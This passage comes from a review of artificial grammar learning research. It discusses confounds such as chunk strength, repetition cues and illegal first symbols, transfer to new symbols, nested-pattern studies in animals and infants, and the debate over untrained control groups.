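With Knowlton and Squire's strings, Kinder and Assmann again found that both grammaticality and chunk strength affected judgements. A regression with nine properties showed that people also preferred strings with a familiar first letter and a familiar pattern of repetitions. Grammaticality still had an effect of its own (p = .047). When they added the presence of each individual letter to the analysis, people tended to reject strings containing J, and the effect of grammaticality was no longer significant (p = .079). They present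 this as evidence against rule learning. But the estimated effect shrank by only about a seventh, from 0.119 to 0.102, so although the evidence for rules was fragile, this result is only weak evidence that grammaticality had no effect.

In the experiment with Meulemans and Van der Linden's strings, students who had studied 125 strings twice accepted grammatical strings *less* often than ungrammatical ones. Kinder and Assmann traced part of this to individual letters. Students tended to reject strings containing F or X, the rarest letters in training, and these letters occurred more often in the grammatical test strings (31 times) than in the ungrammatical ones (24 times). After allowing for this, the analysis still showed a small preference for ungrammatical strings. Since nobody would accept a string because it broke the rules, Kinder and Assmann suspected that they had missed another cue.

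They regarded this reversal as their strongest evidence against rules, because so many varied examples should have made rule learning easier. But the rare letters can't be the full explanation. Replacing letters one for one leaves their frequencies unchanged, so the people tested in 1997 saw equally rare letters without showing the reversal. A simulation in which Kinder and Assmann trained a simple recurrent network on both sets of strings may help reconcile the results. Over a range of learning rates, the network favoured grammatical strings in the first set and ungrammatical strings in the second. At higher learning rates, it favoured grammatical strings in both, because it relied less on individual letters and more on longer fragments. The participants in 1997 might similarly have learned more from each string, though nobody tested this.

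Kinder and Assmann also used the confidence ratings to look for rule knowledge without having to list every cue. Reber had supposed that a person either knows whether a string is grammatical or guesses. If so, plotting how often people accept grammatical strings against how often they accept ungrammatical ones, at each level of confidence, should give a straight line. Converting the proportions to standard scores should turn that line into a curve with an overall slope different from 1. If people instead judge by a graded sense of familiarity, the converted plot should be a straight line with a slope of about 1. The converted plots had slopes of 1.11 and 1.06 and no reliable curve, which fits graded judgements. This counts against Reber's version of rule learning, but Kinder and Assmann accepted that a person with many small rules of different strengths could produce the same pattern of ratings.

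Matching fragment frequency also doesn't control for how well one letter predicts the next. In the four invented study strings, MT and TV both occur twice, but T is the only letter that follows M, while V follows T only two times out of three. Poletiek and Wolters (2009), in *What is learned about fragments in artificial grammar learning?*, propose that people mainly learn these transitional probabilities. If they are right, two sets of strings with equal chunk strength may still differ in the cue people use.

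### A rule that no short fragment contains

Shanks, Johnstone and colleagues changed the grammar instead. They used a biconditional grammar, in which each letter in the first half of a string determines one in the second half. Each string has eight letters, with a dot in the middle. The letters form three pairs, D with F, G with L and K with X. If one member of a pair is in the first position, the other must be in the fifth. The same rule links the second position with the sixth, the third with the seventh and the fourth with the eighth. DFGK.FDLX is grammatical, but DFGK.FDLG is not, because the K in the fourth position requires an X in the eighth.

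The connected letters are four places apart, so no pair or triple contains both of them. The rule allows any letter to follow any other, and familiar fragments need not be more common in grammatical strings. An experimenter can therefore vary fragments and grammaticality separately without searching for unusual strings.

In these experiments, some people only memorised strings. They saw a string, then had to pick it out from a few similar ones. Others knew there were rules and tried to discover them by marking the letters they thought were wrong in faulty strings. After each attempt, they saw the correct version.

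Shanks, Johnstone and Staggs reported in 1997 that people's judgements of strings from an ordinary finite-state grammar depended on similarity to particular study strings, whereas judgements of biconditional strings did not. In five further experiments that Johnstone and Shanks published in 2001, people who had successfully searched for the rules classified new strings almost perfectly. People who had memorised strings judged new ones by familiar fragments and performed at chance, because fragments were useless in this test. They showed no sign of having learned the rules or stored whole strings.

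This is much clearer evidence than any of the regressions, because the two kinds of knowledge lead to very different scores. It also shows that the test can detect rule knowledge when people have it. However, those who searched for rules had received corrections and the memorisers had not, so the groups differed in more than their intentions. A connection across four positions may also be too hard to learn without trying, so failure on this grammar does not prove that people learn no rules from Reber's grammars, in which each letter depends on what came shortly before it.

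### Counting instead of nesting

Similar problems arose in research on whether people and animals can learn nested patterns. In the sentence "The book that the man who hired me wrote deals with politics", "book" goes with "deals", and between them "man" goes with "wrote". A listener has to remember which phrases are unfinished and complete them in the right order. If such nesting can go to any depth, no finite-state grammar can produce exactly the correct sentences. *More than one way to see it*, a review of how individual birds solve visual tasks, describes the ability to process such patterns as necessary but not sufficient for human language.

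In 2004 Fitch and Hauser tested human adults and cotton-top tamarin monkeys on two patterns made from two classes of syllables, A and B, one spoken by a woman and the other by a man. In the pattern (AB)ⁿ the voices alternate, as in ABAB. In AⁿBⁿ a block of As comes before an equally long block of Bs, as in AABB or AAABBB. The adults noticed violations of both patterns, but the tamarins noticed only violations of the alternating one. Two years later, Gentner and colleagues reported that starlings could learn to distinguish AABB from ABAB when the As and Bs were pieces of starling song.

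A learner can tell AABB from ABAB without knowing anything about nesting, because only AABB begins with two items of the same class. The experimenter can prevent this by adding strings with blocks of unequal length, such as AAABB. The learner then has to compare the number of As with the number of Bs. Counting is still enough, because, as *Structured Sequence Learning* points out, the pattern does not require any particular A to go with any particular B. English has a few expressions like this. *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, a study of how people learn a counting pattern, gives the example of an "anti-anti-missile-missile missile", which is correct as long as there is one more "missile" than "anti". If the longest test string has only three As, a learner could even memorize the few acceptable strings instead of counting.

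Experiments suggest that both birds and people use these shortcuts. Van Heijningen and colleagues (2009) found that simple rules could explain how zebra finches told such patterns apart. De Vries and colleagues (2008) trained people on nested sequences and found no evidence that they had learned the nesting. Participants appeared to identify incorrect sequences by counting or noticing repetitions.

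A better test pairs each A with its own B. A₁A₂B₂B₁ is then nested, while A₁A₂B₁B₂ has the same items in the wrong order. Rey and colleagues trained baboons on individual pairs of symbols, then showed them the first symbols of two pairs and let them choose the partners. The baboons most often chose B₂ and then B₁, the nested order. But they may have chosen the partner of the symbol they had seen most recently and then the one that was left, which produces a nested sequence without any representation of its structure.

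In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, two crows learned to peck four brackets in nested orders, with one pair inside the other. Random pecking would succeed about 4 per cent of the time. Occasional test trials combined two pairs that had each been the inner pair in training and had never appeared together, so the crows could not rely on remembering which pair belonged on the outside. They received a reward for any order of four pecks, so the test could not teach them the nested one. This design rules out counting and memory of the training sequences as explanations, but it is harder to rule out that the crows ordered the brackets by recent associations.

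### Pauses and sounds

Peña and colleagues (2002) studied non-adjacent dependencies, in which one item predicts another even though the material between them varies. In their three-syllable invented words, the first syllable determined the last, so *pu* was paired with *ki*, *be* with *ga*, and *ta* with *du*. The middle syllable was *li*, *ra* or *fo*. French-speaking adults listened to a stream of these words and then chose between new items that followed the pattern, such as *pubeki*, and sequences that they had heard across a word boundary. They preferred the new items when the researchers inserted 25-millisecond silences between words, too short to notice consciously, but not when the stream had no pauses. Peña and colleagues concluded that people use statistics to find words but a different, rule-like process to learn their structure.

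Zuidema and colleagues use this experiment as an example of cues that came to light only after publication. All the first and last syllables began with a stop consonant, such as *p*, *b* or *k*, while the middle ones began with *l*, *r* or *f*. Later experiments by other researchers showed that this sound pattern influenced the results, as did the pauses, which separate the words and also mark which syllables come first and last. *Pubeki* begins and ends with syllables in their usual places, whereas a sequence that crosses a word boundary does not. A listener could therefore choose *pubeki* without knowing that *pu* goes with *ki*. To rule this out, the test needs an alternative such as *pubega*, which also has a proper first and last syllable but pairs the wrong ones.

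### Letting a program choose the strings

Human judgement is a poor way to select strings that differ in only one respect. Experimenters know which result they hope for and may be able to guess how people will respond to an item, so they may unintentionally choose items that are likely to produce that result. Zuidema and colleagues cite a study by Forster in which researchers accurately predicted how quickly participants would recognise words just by looking at the words.

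In 2008 Bailey and Pothos released AGL StimSelect, a program that selects training and test strings. The researcher specifies a grammar and the properties the strings should have, such as equal chunk strength in the grammatical and ungrammatical sets, and the program searches for strings that meet these conditions. The brain-imaging study *Implicit structured sequence learning* similarly generated 569 grammatical strings of 5 to 12 letters and calculated the chunk strength of each before choosing which to use.

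The search for suitable strings can be enormous. Zuidema and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Elazar and colleagues on whether Spanish speakers more easily find invented words whose syllable pairs are common in Spanish. One such word, "nibemo", contains the common pairs *nibe* and *bemo*, neither of which is a Spanish word. The experiment required eight words with common pairs and eight with rare pairs. Both sets had to use the same syllables in the same positions, and no syllable could occur twice in a set. That left more than three quadrillion possible sets. Elazar and colleagues used backtracking, in which a program adds one word at a time and, when no remaining word fits, removes the last one and tries another.

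A program balances only the properties it is told to balance, so it would have prevented the problem with rare letters in Meulemans and Van der Linden's strings only if they had thought to include individual letters. Researchers don't always need balance. The 2024 study *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning* deliberately used ungrammatical sequences with lower chunk strength than the grammatical ones. That makes sense for testing whether a memory task can detect learning at all, but the scores then can't show what people have learned.

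### New strings for each learner

Most of these experiments gave every participant the same test strings. The usual statistical tests estimate how far the result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other strings. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of treating the few words researchers chose as if they were the whole language.

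Knowlton and Squire had eight strings in each of their four groups, so if some oddity makes everyone accept a string they would otherwise have rejected, that group's average rises by 12.5 points. That is more than the 10-point difference between their grammatical and ungrammatical strings of high chunk strength. Testing more people on the same eight strings makes the measurement more precise but doesn't reduce this error. Kinder and Assmann successfully repeated the experiment in Germany, but they used the same strings, so their result has the same limitation.

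Statistical models that treat both people and strings as samples can account for some of this uncertainty, but eight strings provide little information about other strings. A more direct remedy is to have a program draw new training and test strings for each participant. An unusual letter or memorable fragment may then help one person and mislead another, so these effects tend to cancel out across the group.

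Drawing strings at random does not remove a cue created by how the strings are made. If every ungrammatical string is a grammatical one with a random letter changed, the grammatical strings will have higher chunk strength in almost every draw, and averaging over a thousand participants will not remove the difference. The program has to apply the balancing conditions each time it makes a new list. It also needs a grammar that produces many more strings than any one person sees. A small grammar with strict conditions may allow only a handful of acceptable lists, so participants would again be judging mostly the same strings.

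## Does success with new symbols show abstract knowledge?

A transfer test removes familiar fragments, rather than balancing them, by replacing the letters and keeping the grammar. Suppose people study strings from Reber and Allen's grammar, and the experimenter then writes J for M, D for T, B for V, F for X and H for R throughout the test. MTTV becomes JDDB. The same arrows produce it, with new labels, but none of its pairs or triples occurred in training. Every test string has a chunk strength of zero, so someone who knows only which letters go together seems to have no basis for judging the strings.

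Reber introduced the method in 1969 with a memory task. People memorised one list of grammatical strings after another and found each new list easier. They kept this advantage when the letters changed but the grammar stayed the same, and lost it when the grammar changed. Reber concluded that they had learned "abstract structures to which a particular set of symbols are assigned". The result seemed to rule out both rival accounts, because remembered fragments and strings both consist of particular letters. It also resembled natural language, where people can use a newly learned word in sentence patterns they already know.

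### From letters to tones and syllables

In most later transfer experiments, people judged whether new strings were grammatical. In an experiment published in 1995, Altmann, Dienes and Goode switched between sight and hearing as well as changing the symbols. Each letter corresponded to a musical tone, but nobody told the participants. Those who had studied letter strings judged 56 per cent of tone sequences correctly, and those who had studied tones judged 54 per cent of letter strings correctly. Control groups scored 49 per cent on tones and 50 per cent on letters.

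Three further experiments also showed transfer. The effect was largest in the fourth experiment, reported in Tunney (1999), *Artificial Grammar Learning and the Transfer of Sequential Dependencies*. People who had studied sequences of graphic symbols correctly judged 71 per cent of new symbol sequences and 65 per cent of nonsense-syllable sequences. People who had studied scrambled sequences scored 51 and 49 per cent.

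Knowlton and Squire tested transfer in 14 ordinary participants and nine patients with amnesia. Everyone took four tests, each with a different grammar. The letters stayed the same in two tests and changed in the other two, and the participants knew this.

| Percentage correct | Same letters | New letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, first pair of tests | 59.9 | 56.1 |
| Ordinary participants, second pair | 65.5 | 60.7 |
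| Patients, first pair | 57.2 | 54.6 |
| Patients, second pair | 60.9 | 57.3 |

All eight scores were reliably above 50 per cent. Knowlton and Squire concluded that abstract knowledge of the rules influences people's judgements, although they had no untrained group to compare these scores with. They doubted that people consciously worked out which new letter stood for which old one, since the patients would have had trouble remembering the study strings. They thought it more likely that people had learned where letters may repeat or alternate, for example that one double letter cannot follow another. This knowledge is abstract in that it does not depend on particular letters, but it is much less than knowledge of the whole grammar.

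### Abstract or abstractable?

In *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Redington and Chater (1996) accepted that transfer was probably real, but not that it showed abstract knowledge.

Someone could memorise MTTTTV letter by letter without ever thinking about its structure. When JDDDDB appears in the test, they could recall MTTTTV and notice that both strings consist of one letter, then another letter four times, then a third. Their memory of MTTTTV contains no general pattern, but they can derive one from it. Redington and Chater call such knowledge "abstractable" to distinguish it from knowledge that is already abstract. A learner who remembers the study strings accurately can abstract from them during the test anything they could have abstracted during training, so a correct answer doesn't show when the abstraction took place.

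Brooks and Vokey had made a similar proposal in 1991 to defend the exemplar account. They called the comparison "abstract analogy". In their experiment, people judged 56 per cent of strings in new letters correctly, and they were more likely to accept a string if its pattern closely matched a particular study string. But they had studied only 16 strings, four times each and for as long as they liked, so they probably remembered them unusually well. The similar strings also shared more fragments with the study strings than the other strings did, a familiar flaw that Perruchet pointed out.

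Redington and Chater extended the idea of analogy to fragments. A learner who remembers that strings can begin with MT might see a new string beginning with JD and try reading J as M and D as T. If the rest of the string then matches other remembered fragments, the learner accepts it.

### Working out the new letters

In the usual transfer test, each new letter consistently replaces one original letter. Redington and Chater showed how little information a learner needs to work out which letter replaces which. (Their version of the grammar has an S where Reber and Allen's has a T.) Suppose a learner remembers only the pairs that began the study strings (MT, MV and VX) and then sees the test strings JDHBHF, BFHHHH and JBHFJ.

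Two letters, D and B, follow an initial J. In the study strings, two letters could follow an initial M but only X could follow an initial V, so J must be M. B also begins a string, and V was the only old letter that could both begin a string and follow M, so B is V. F follows an initial B, so F is X. D must be T, the only other letter that could follow an initial M. That leaves H for R. After three strings, the learner can translate the rest of the test back into the old letters and judge it by familiar fragments.

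The first of these strings is ungrammatical, since it stands for MTRVRX and R cannot follow T, but the error comes too late to affect the reasoning. An error in the first two letters would be more serious. Redington and Chater report such an error in 16 per cent of test strings, but they count only strings that begin with an illegal letter. Including strings with an illegal first pair raises the share to 26 per cent (13 of 50). Three strings drawn at random would all begin legally only about 40 per cent of the time, so a learner would often have to correct an early guess, and could use further strings and other remembered fragments to do so.

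### A program that knows only fragments

Redington and Chater wrote deliberately simple programs, which they called toy models, to show that transfer is possible without abstract knowledge. They did not claim that people reason this way.

A typical toy model stores every pair, or every triple, that occurs in the study strings. When it receives a test string in new letters, it looks for a way to replace each new letter with a different old one so that the result contains only stored fragments. It classes the string as good if such a replacement exists and bad otherwise. The program then accepts half of the test strings. If more than half are good, it chooses among them at random, and if fewer than half are good, it accepts them all and adds randomly chosen bad ones.

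Suppose the study strings contained only the pairs VX and XV. The new string BFBF is good because B can stand for V and F for X. BFFB is bad because FF would have to stand for a double letter, and the study strings had none.

With Reber and Allen's grammar, the result depends heavily on whether the program stores pairs or triples. A program that stores pairs can map JDDJ to VTTV, since VT, TT and TV all occur in grammatical strings. A program that stores triples must reject JDDJ. D must stand for T or R, the only letters that can double, and in either case no letter for J makes both triples legal. VTTV fails because VTT never occurs, and XRRX fails because RRX never does.

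The programs came in fifteen versions. Some marked the beginnings and ends of strings, some stored only the fragments found there, and one stored whole strings. Redington and Chater ran them on the materials from earlier experiments. In one of these, by St. John and Shanks, people had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical string. If a program finds a good reading for a proportion g of the grammatical strings and a proportion u of the ungrammatical ones, and guesses when both strings in a choice are good or both are bad, its expected score is:

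score = (1 + g − u) / 2

A program that found a good reading for 90 per cent of the grammatical strings and 50 per cent of the ungrammatical ones would score 70 per cent. The table shows the percentage correct with new symbols for people and for the programs that stored pairs or triples from anywhere in a string.

| Test strings from | People | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. John and Shanks | 59 | 50 | 68–72 |
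| Brooks and Vokey | 56 | 50 | 62–69 |
| Altmann and colleagues, experiments 1 and 2 | 55 | 51–58 | 52–66 |
| Altmann and colleagues, experiment 3 | 58 | 53–63 | 61–70 |
| Altmann and colleagues, experiment 4 | 65 | 52–54 | 58–59 |

In the first four rows, at least some of the programs that knew triples did better than people. To explain the cases where the programs did much better, Redington and Chater supposed that people remember only some of the fragments. Pairs were often useless, which agrees with a 1994 experiment by Gomez and Schvaneveldt in which people could judge strings in new letters after studying whole strings, but not after studying isolated pairs.

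In the fourth experiment by Altmann and colleagues, however, people scored 65 per cent, more than any of the fifteen programs. The best program, which stored whole strings, scored 61. Redington and Chater offered a partial explanation. Their programs look for a new correspondence between the symbols for every string, but in this experiment the correspondence never changed. A learner who discovered it could approach the score for unchanged symbols, which was 83 to 89 per cent for these programs. But they explained only roughly how a program might discover and keep the correspondence, and Tunney criticises them for this.

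Tunney also objects that no single program matched people in both conditions. In the first experiment by Altmann and colleagues, people scored 58 per cent in the medium they had studied and 55 per cent in the new one. The program that scored 58 per cent with unchanged symbols used only the last pair in each string, and it fell to 50 per cent with new symbols. With fifteen versions to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits a single result. This is a good reason not to treat the programs as a theory of what people do, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that knowledge of fragments can be enough for transfer.

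Tunney also makes a weaker objection, that the programs, unlike people, could not reject strings with legal pairs in illegal places. This is true of the programs that stored pairs. But on Gomez and Schvaneveldt's strings, the programs that stored triples rejected these errors far more reliably than people did when the letters were new.

### Repeated symbols and first symbols

A toy model can replace the symbols differently in each string, so only the pattern of repetitions affects its answer. Any string of four different letters can be translated into MVRX, which is grammatical, so the model also accepts the translation of MXVT, which is not. The model stores only fragments made of particular letters, but a learner who had stored only repetition patterns could give the same answers.

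People may also rely on repetitions. Gomez, Gerken and Schvaneveldt (2000), in *The basis of transfer in artificial grammar learning*, trained people on grammars with and without repeated elements. People learned a lot about which symbols could follow which, and used this knowledge as long as the symbols stayed the same. With new symbols, they succeeded only when there were repetitions. This is hard to reconcile with Reber's account, since a person who had learned the grammar independently of its symbols should not need repetitions.

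Altmann and colleagues seemed to have found evidence against this explanation. In their third experiment, 43 per cent of the test sequences contained no repeated symbol, and people could still tell which of these were grammatical. Tunney and Altmann (1999), in *The Transfer Effect in Artificial Grammar Learning*, repeated the demonstration and found, from the sequences people got right, that a single cue had led people to reject some of the ungrammatical ones. When Tunney and Altmann removed this cue, people could no longer tell grammatical from ungrammatical sequences in the new symbols.

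The cue was an illegal first symbol. In this grammar, only two symbols can begin a sequence, and they appear nowhere else. In the fourth experiment of 1995, the researchers made 35 per cent of the ungrammatical sequences by moving the first symbol. A person who rejected only those sequences would score 67.5 per cent, slightly above the 65 per cent that people achieved. The cue may also explain why people did better than the toy models, which treat each string separately and so can't detect that it begins with a symbol that rarely comes first. Training evidently helped people to use the cue, because those who had studied scrambled sequences performed at chance. But people could use it by knowing only that few symbols can come first, without knowing how one symbol depends on another.

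Two years later, the same researchers found in *Two modes of transfer in artificial grammar learning* (Tunney and Altmann, 2001) that people can sometimes transfer such dependencies after all. In their experiment, participants could succeed only by using dependencies between different symbols. Changing how often the symbols occurred impaired this transfer but hardly affected transfer based on repetitions. Frequency probably matters because people who can't use repetitions have to match old and new symbols by how often they occur and what they occur with. That takes many strings, whereas one string is enough when people can use repetitions.

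### Infants and the ABA pattern

The best-known transfer experiments outside this tradition use only repetition patterns. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants about two minutes of three-syllable sequences. Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The test sequences used new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The researchers measured how long the infants looked towards a flashing light while each sequence played. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer during sequences with the unfamiliar pattern.

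The first experiment had a phonetic flaw. The vocal cords vibrate for the consonants in "ga" and "wo" but not for those in "ti" and "fe". "Ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" share a pattern of voicing (voiced, unvoiced, voiced), and an infant might have recognised that without noticing that the first and last syllables were identical. In the second experiment, all the training syllables began with voiced consonants, and only the test syllables differed in voicing, as in "ba po ba". The infants could no longer have learned the voicing pattern in training, and again 15 of 16 looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. A third experiment compared ABB with AAB. Both contain a syllable twice in a row, so the infants could not tell them apart just by noticing an immediate repetition. All 16 looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern.

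Gomez and Gerken (1999) found transfer with a more complex grammar. Twelve-month-olds who had heard strings of nonsense syllables could later recognise the same grammar in strings made of new syllables.

Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules with variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", which apply to any syllable. Redington and Chater's argument shows that the infants need not have formed such a rule during training. A toy model that had stored the pairs in "ga ti ga" and similar sequences would accept "wo fe wo" by treating "wo" as "ga" and "fe" as "ti". It would reject "wo fe fe" because no syllable had occurred twice in a row in training. The model still relies on variables, because it can let any new syllable stand for any old one and check that two occurrences of a syllable stand for the same thing. Its designer built in those abilities, and infants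 would need something equivalent.

Simple recurrent networks seemed unable to apply what they had learned to new syllables. If each syllable has its own input unit, training changes a unit's connections only if its syllable occurs. When "wo" first appears, its unit's connections still have their arbitrary starting values, and nothing the network has learned about "ga" applies to it. Marcus and colleagues reported that such a network failed on their task.

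Altmann and Dienes replied that a modified network could transfer what it learned to new symbols. Tunney describes the design, which Altmann and Dienes developed with Gao. The network has separate input and output units for the old and new symbols, and both sets connect to a shared core. The researchers train the network on the old symbols, then freeze the core. During the test, the network predicts each next symbol, and its errors change only the connections between the new symbols and the core. Since the frozen core still follows the old grammar, the network can improve its predictions only by giving each new symbol the role of a suitable old one. The network reproduced both the transfer between letters and tones and the accompanying drop in scores.

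Seidenberg and Elman instead began by training a network to report whether two syllables were the same. Marcus objected that the teaching signal already contained the rule, since something outside the network had to determine which syllables matched.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a rule. Neither reply shows that an ordinary recurrent network would generalise as infants do, because one adds a separate phase for learning new symbols and the other adds earlier training in sameness. Marcus could regard these additions as ways of building a rule into a network, while his critics could regard them as plausible features of a brain that learns by association. The modified network treats repeated symbols like any others, so it should transfer a grammar without repetitions just as well as one with them. Adults failed to transfer grammars without repetitions in the experiments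 by Gomez, Gerken and Schvaneveldt, and managed it only under favourable conditions in those by Tunney and Altmann. Today's transformers can also pick up a pattern from the sequence they are processing without any change to their weights (in-context learning), so they too may form abstractions during the test.

### When does the abstraction happen?

If people who have studied a grammar do reliably better with new symbols than people who haven't, they must know more than particular symbols that they can't relate to others. But they could still have stored only fragments or whole strings and compared the new strings with these during the test. Unless the experimenter removes repetitions and illegal first symbols, a transfer test also can't show that people know anything about the grammar beyond those two features.

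Redington and Chater suggested three ways to find out whether people form abstract knowledge during learning. Researchers could ask people what they know, although people might work out the pattern only to answer the question. Researchers could also argue that storing every example would take too much memory, which is plausible for the past tenses of a whole language but not for twenty strings of letters. Or they could use a test that gives people no reason to look for a pattern.

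An experiment by Gomez in 1997 comes close to the third suggestion. People saw letters on a screen one at a time and pressed the matching key as fast as they could, without knowing that the letters followed a grammar. When the letters stayed the same, they later responded more slowly to illegal triples than to grammatical ones, and the difference was larger than in untrained people. When the letters changed, trained people performed no differently from untrained ones. There was thus no transfer in a task that left little opportunity to work out how the new letters corresponded to the old. Tunney cautions that knowledge acquired through key presses may be unusually dependent on the particular letters.

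In another experiment that year, Gomez gave people a classification test and also asked which fragments they recognised from the study strings. Only those who recognised fragments best could use their knowledge with new letters, and they could use it only to reject illegal pairs. One would expect this if people need the old fragments to interpret the new letters.

Poor transfer is ambiguous too. People may know the structure but fail to discover which symbols correspond, or their knowledge may depend on the symbols themselves. Dienes and Altmann, in *Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains*, separated these possibilities by using symbols with an obvious correspondence, such as a red square and the word "red". People studied rows of either coloured squares or colour names, then judged both kinds. Half of the participants learned one grammar and half another, and the test mixed strings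 from both, so strings that were grammatical for one group were ungrammatical for the other. People averaged 67 per cent correct in the form they had studied and about 63 in the other. They lost roughly a quarter of their advantage over chance even though the correspondence was obvious, so some of their knowledge must have depended on the form in which they had learned it.

Dienes and Altmann then replaced the colour names with letters, which have no natural connection to colours, and asked people how confident they were in each answer. Scores were 55 to 58 per cent with the new symbols, compared with 73 to 75 per cent with the old ones. But when people said they were guessing, they still classified 60 to 63 per cent of the new-symbol strings correctly. They were also no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. If people match new symbols to old ones during the test,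 they seem able to do it without knowing they have succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with deliberately working out that J stands for M.

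## What should a trained learner be compared with?

Many scores in these experiments, especially those with new symbols, are within ten points of 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. They are evidence of learning only if people who never studied the grammar would score 50 per cent, which is not always the case.

An untrained group tested by Dulany, Carlson and Dewey in 1984 scored 56 per cent. Redington and Chater later found 57 per cent in another untrained group, and Dienes told them of an unpublished group that scored 60. In *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* (2003), Rolf Reber (not Arthur Reber, who started the field) and Perruchet listed 16 untrained groups, three of them new. These groups' scores ranged from 45 to 60 per cent, with a mean of 50.4.

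One explanation Redington and Chater suggested is that people might learn during the test. Most ungrammatical strings differ only slightly from grammatical ones, so someone working through the list can form an impression of a typical string and reject the odd ones. Reber and Allen's materials included eight strings with an illegal first letter, and six of these were among the ten ungrammatical strings that Redington and Chater's untrained participants found easiest to reject.

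Alternatively, people might arrive with preferences, such as one for strings that look orderly. Dulany suspected that participants recognised MTV, the television channel, and MTM, the initials of the actress Mary Tyler Moore. But only MTV is grammatical, so accepting both would do no better than guessing.

Reber and Perruchet favoured the second explanation. They argued that learning during the test should raise scores on average, but the mean of the 16 groups was no different from 50.

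### What untrained people prefer

Reber and Perruchet tested 60 students in Dijon to find out what these preferences are. Half memorised 20 grammatical strings for five minutes and half studied nothing. All then judged 40 new strings. Some students saw the strings in letters that are rare in French (H, K, Q, X and Z), and others saw them with common letters replacing these one for one.

| Letters | Untrained, % correct | Trained, % correct | Difference |
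|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 44.6 | 55.6 | 11.0 |
| Common | 51.3 | 56.2 | 4.9 |

The trained groups scored almost the same, but subtraction makes it look as if people learned twice as much from rare letters. The groups had only 13 to 17 members each, and the gap between the two differences could be due to chance (p = .137).

The answers of the untrained groups were far from random. Reber and Perruchet described each string by whether it was grammatical and by five other features, such as how many different letters it contained and whether it began and ended with the same letter. Together, these six features accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often untrained people accepted a string, and about one third of the variation for trained people. Untrained people preferred strings with few different letters but tended to reject those with a double letter. Reber and Perruchet suggest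 that people had heard the task was hard, so they assumed that anything as obvious as a double letter could not be the answer.

Training removed or reversed some preferences and left at least one unchanged. The effect of double letters disappeared in the trained groups. Reber and Perruchet say that no such feature reliably influenced trained people, but their results include two significant effects. With rare letters, trained people preferred strings with a greater number of different letters, the opposite of the untrained preference. With common letters, they disliked strings in which recurring letters filled many positions, as much as untrained people did.

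### The additivity assumption

Researchers who subtract the untrained score use the formula

L = E − C

where L is the amount learned, E the trained (experimental) group's score and C the untrained control group's score. The formula works only if trained people keep their original preferences at full strength and add their new knowledge on top. Reber and Perruchet call this the additivity assumption. It can't hold for someone who reaches 100 per cent, since irrelevant preferences then have no influence left.

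Subtracting the untrained group's score from the trained group's can mislead in either direction if training changes the preferences people started with. If both groups score 60 per cent, the difference is zero, but the trained group may have replaced a preference that happened to favour correct answers with real knowledge. If the trained group scores 50 per cent and the untrained group 40, the difference looks like learning, but the trained group may only have dropped a preference that happened to favour wrong answers.

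In a second experiment, with 91 students, Reber and Perruchet compared several control groups, using the rare letters throughout. One group studied random strings. Another studied the grammatical strings with each string's letters scrambled, which kept their lengths and letter frequencies. The last column shows how a double letter affected acceptance. Zero means it had no effect, and a negative number means people tended to reject strings with one.

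| Studied before the test | % correct | Effect of a double letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8 | −0.82 |
| Random strings | 59.2 | −0.47 |
| Scrambled strings | 53.9 | 0.03 |
| Grammatical strings | 55.3 | 0.08 |

The grammar group showed learning when compared with the untrained group, but not when compared with either of the other groups. People who had studied random strings even scored higher than the grammar group, though not reliably.

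Reber and Perruchet therefore recommended that control participants study material as close as possible to the real training strings, leaving out only what the researcher wants to test. These controls should also score about 50 per cent, because any other score suggests that the test favours an irrelevant preference. Their own materials fail the second requirement, since the random-string group scored well above 50 per cent. By their standard, this experiment could not have measured how much anyone learned about the grammar.

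They also used their results to predict the scores of 11 untrained groups in published experiments from the features of the test strings. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.74, which is less impressive than it sounds because five of those groups judged the same strings. The average prediction for all five was 54 per cent, but their actual scores ranged from 49 to 55.5, a spread that preferences alone don't explain. Redington and Chater had noticed that Dulany's group, which scored highest of the five, had to underline the part of each string that mattered, which may have made people look harder.

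### Dienes and Altmann's reply

Dienes and Altmann (2003), in *Measuring learning using an untrained control group*, agreed that additivity is usually false. They had always thought of learning as replacing one set of preferences with another. But they denied that comparing trained people with an untrained group requires additivity. For them, people have learned if their knowledge agrees better with the grammar than it did at the start. Such people should outscore an untrained group whether the new knowledge replaces the old preferences or adds to them. Even a rise from 40 to 50 per cent can therefore count as learning. They added that Reber and Perruchet had themselves needed untrained groups to show how training changes preferences.

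Perruchet and Reber (2003) answered with an invented example in *Why untrained control groups provide invalid baselines*. A grammar allows any three letters as long as the middle one is T or L, and the test contains five grammatical and five ungrammatical strings. Untrained people accept every string without a double letter. Trained people have learned nothing about the middle letter but no longer judge strings by whether they contain double letters, so they score 50 per cent.

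| Grammatical strings with a double letter | Ungrammatical strings with a double letter | Untrained score | Apparent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 40% | +10 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 60% | −10 |

The three tests differ only in a few irrelevant letters, and nobody's knowledge changes between them. Double letters are irrelevant to this grammar because they are exactly as common in its strings as in random ones.

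The example refutes the claim that scoring higher than an untrained group is enough to show learning about the grammar. It doesn't affect two of Dienes and Altmann's other points: that an untrained group can reveal how training changes people's judgements, and that what people learned matters more than whether they learned. Drawing new strings for each participant should also narrow the dispute, because Perruchet and Reber accept that irrelevant features would balance out over a very large number of different tests. New strings would not balance features that the grammar itself produces, such as symmetry, but Dienes and Altmann reasonably count noticing those as part of learning the grammar.

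### Training two groups on two grammars

To avoid much of the problem, Redington and Chater had already proposed the crossover design that Dienes and Altmann used with coloured squares and colour names. One group studies strings from grammar A and another studies strings from grammar B, with the same letters and similar lengths. Both groups then judge the same test strings, half from each grammar.

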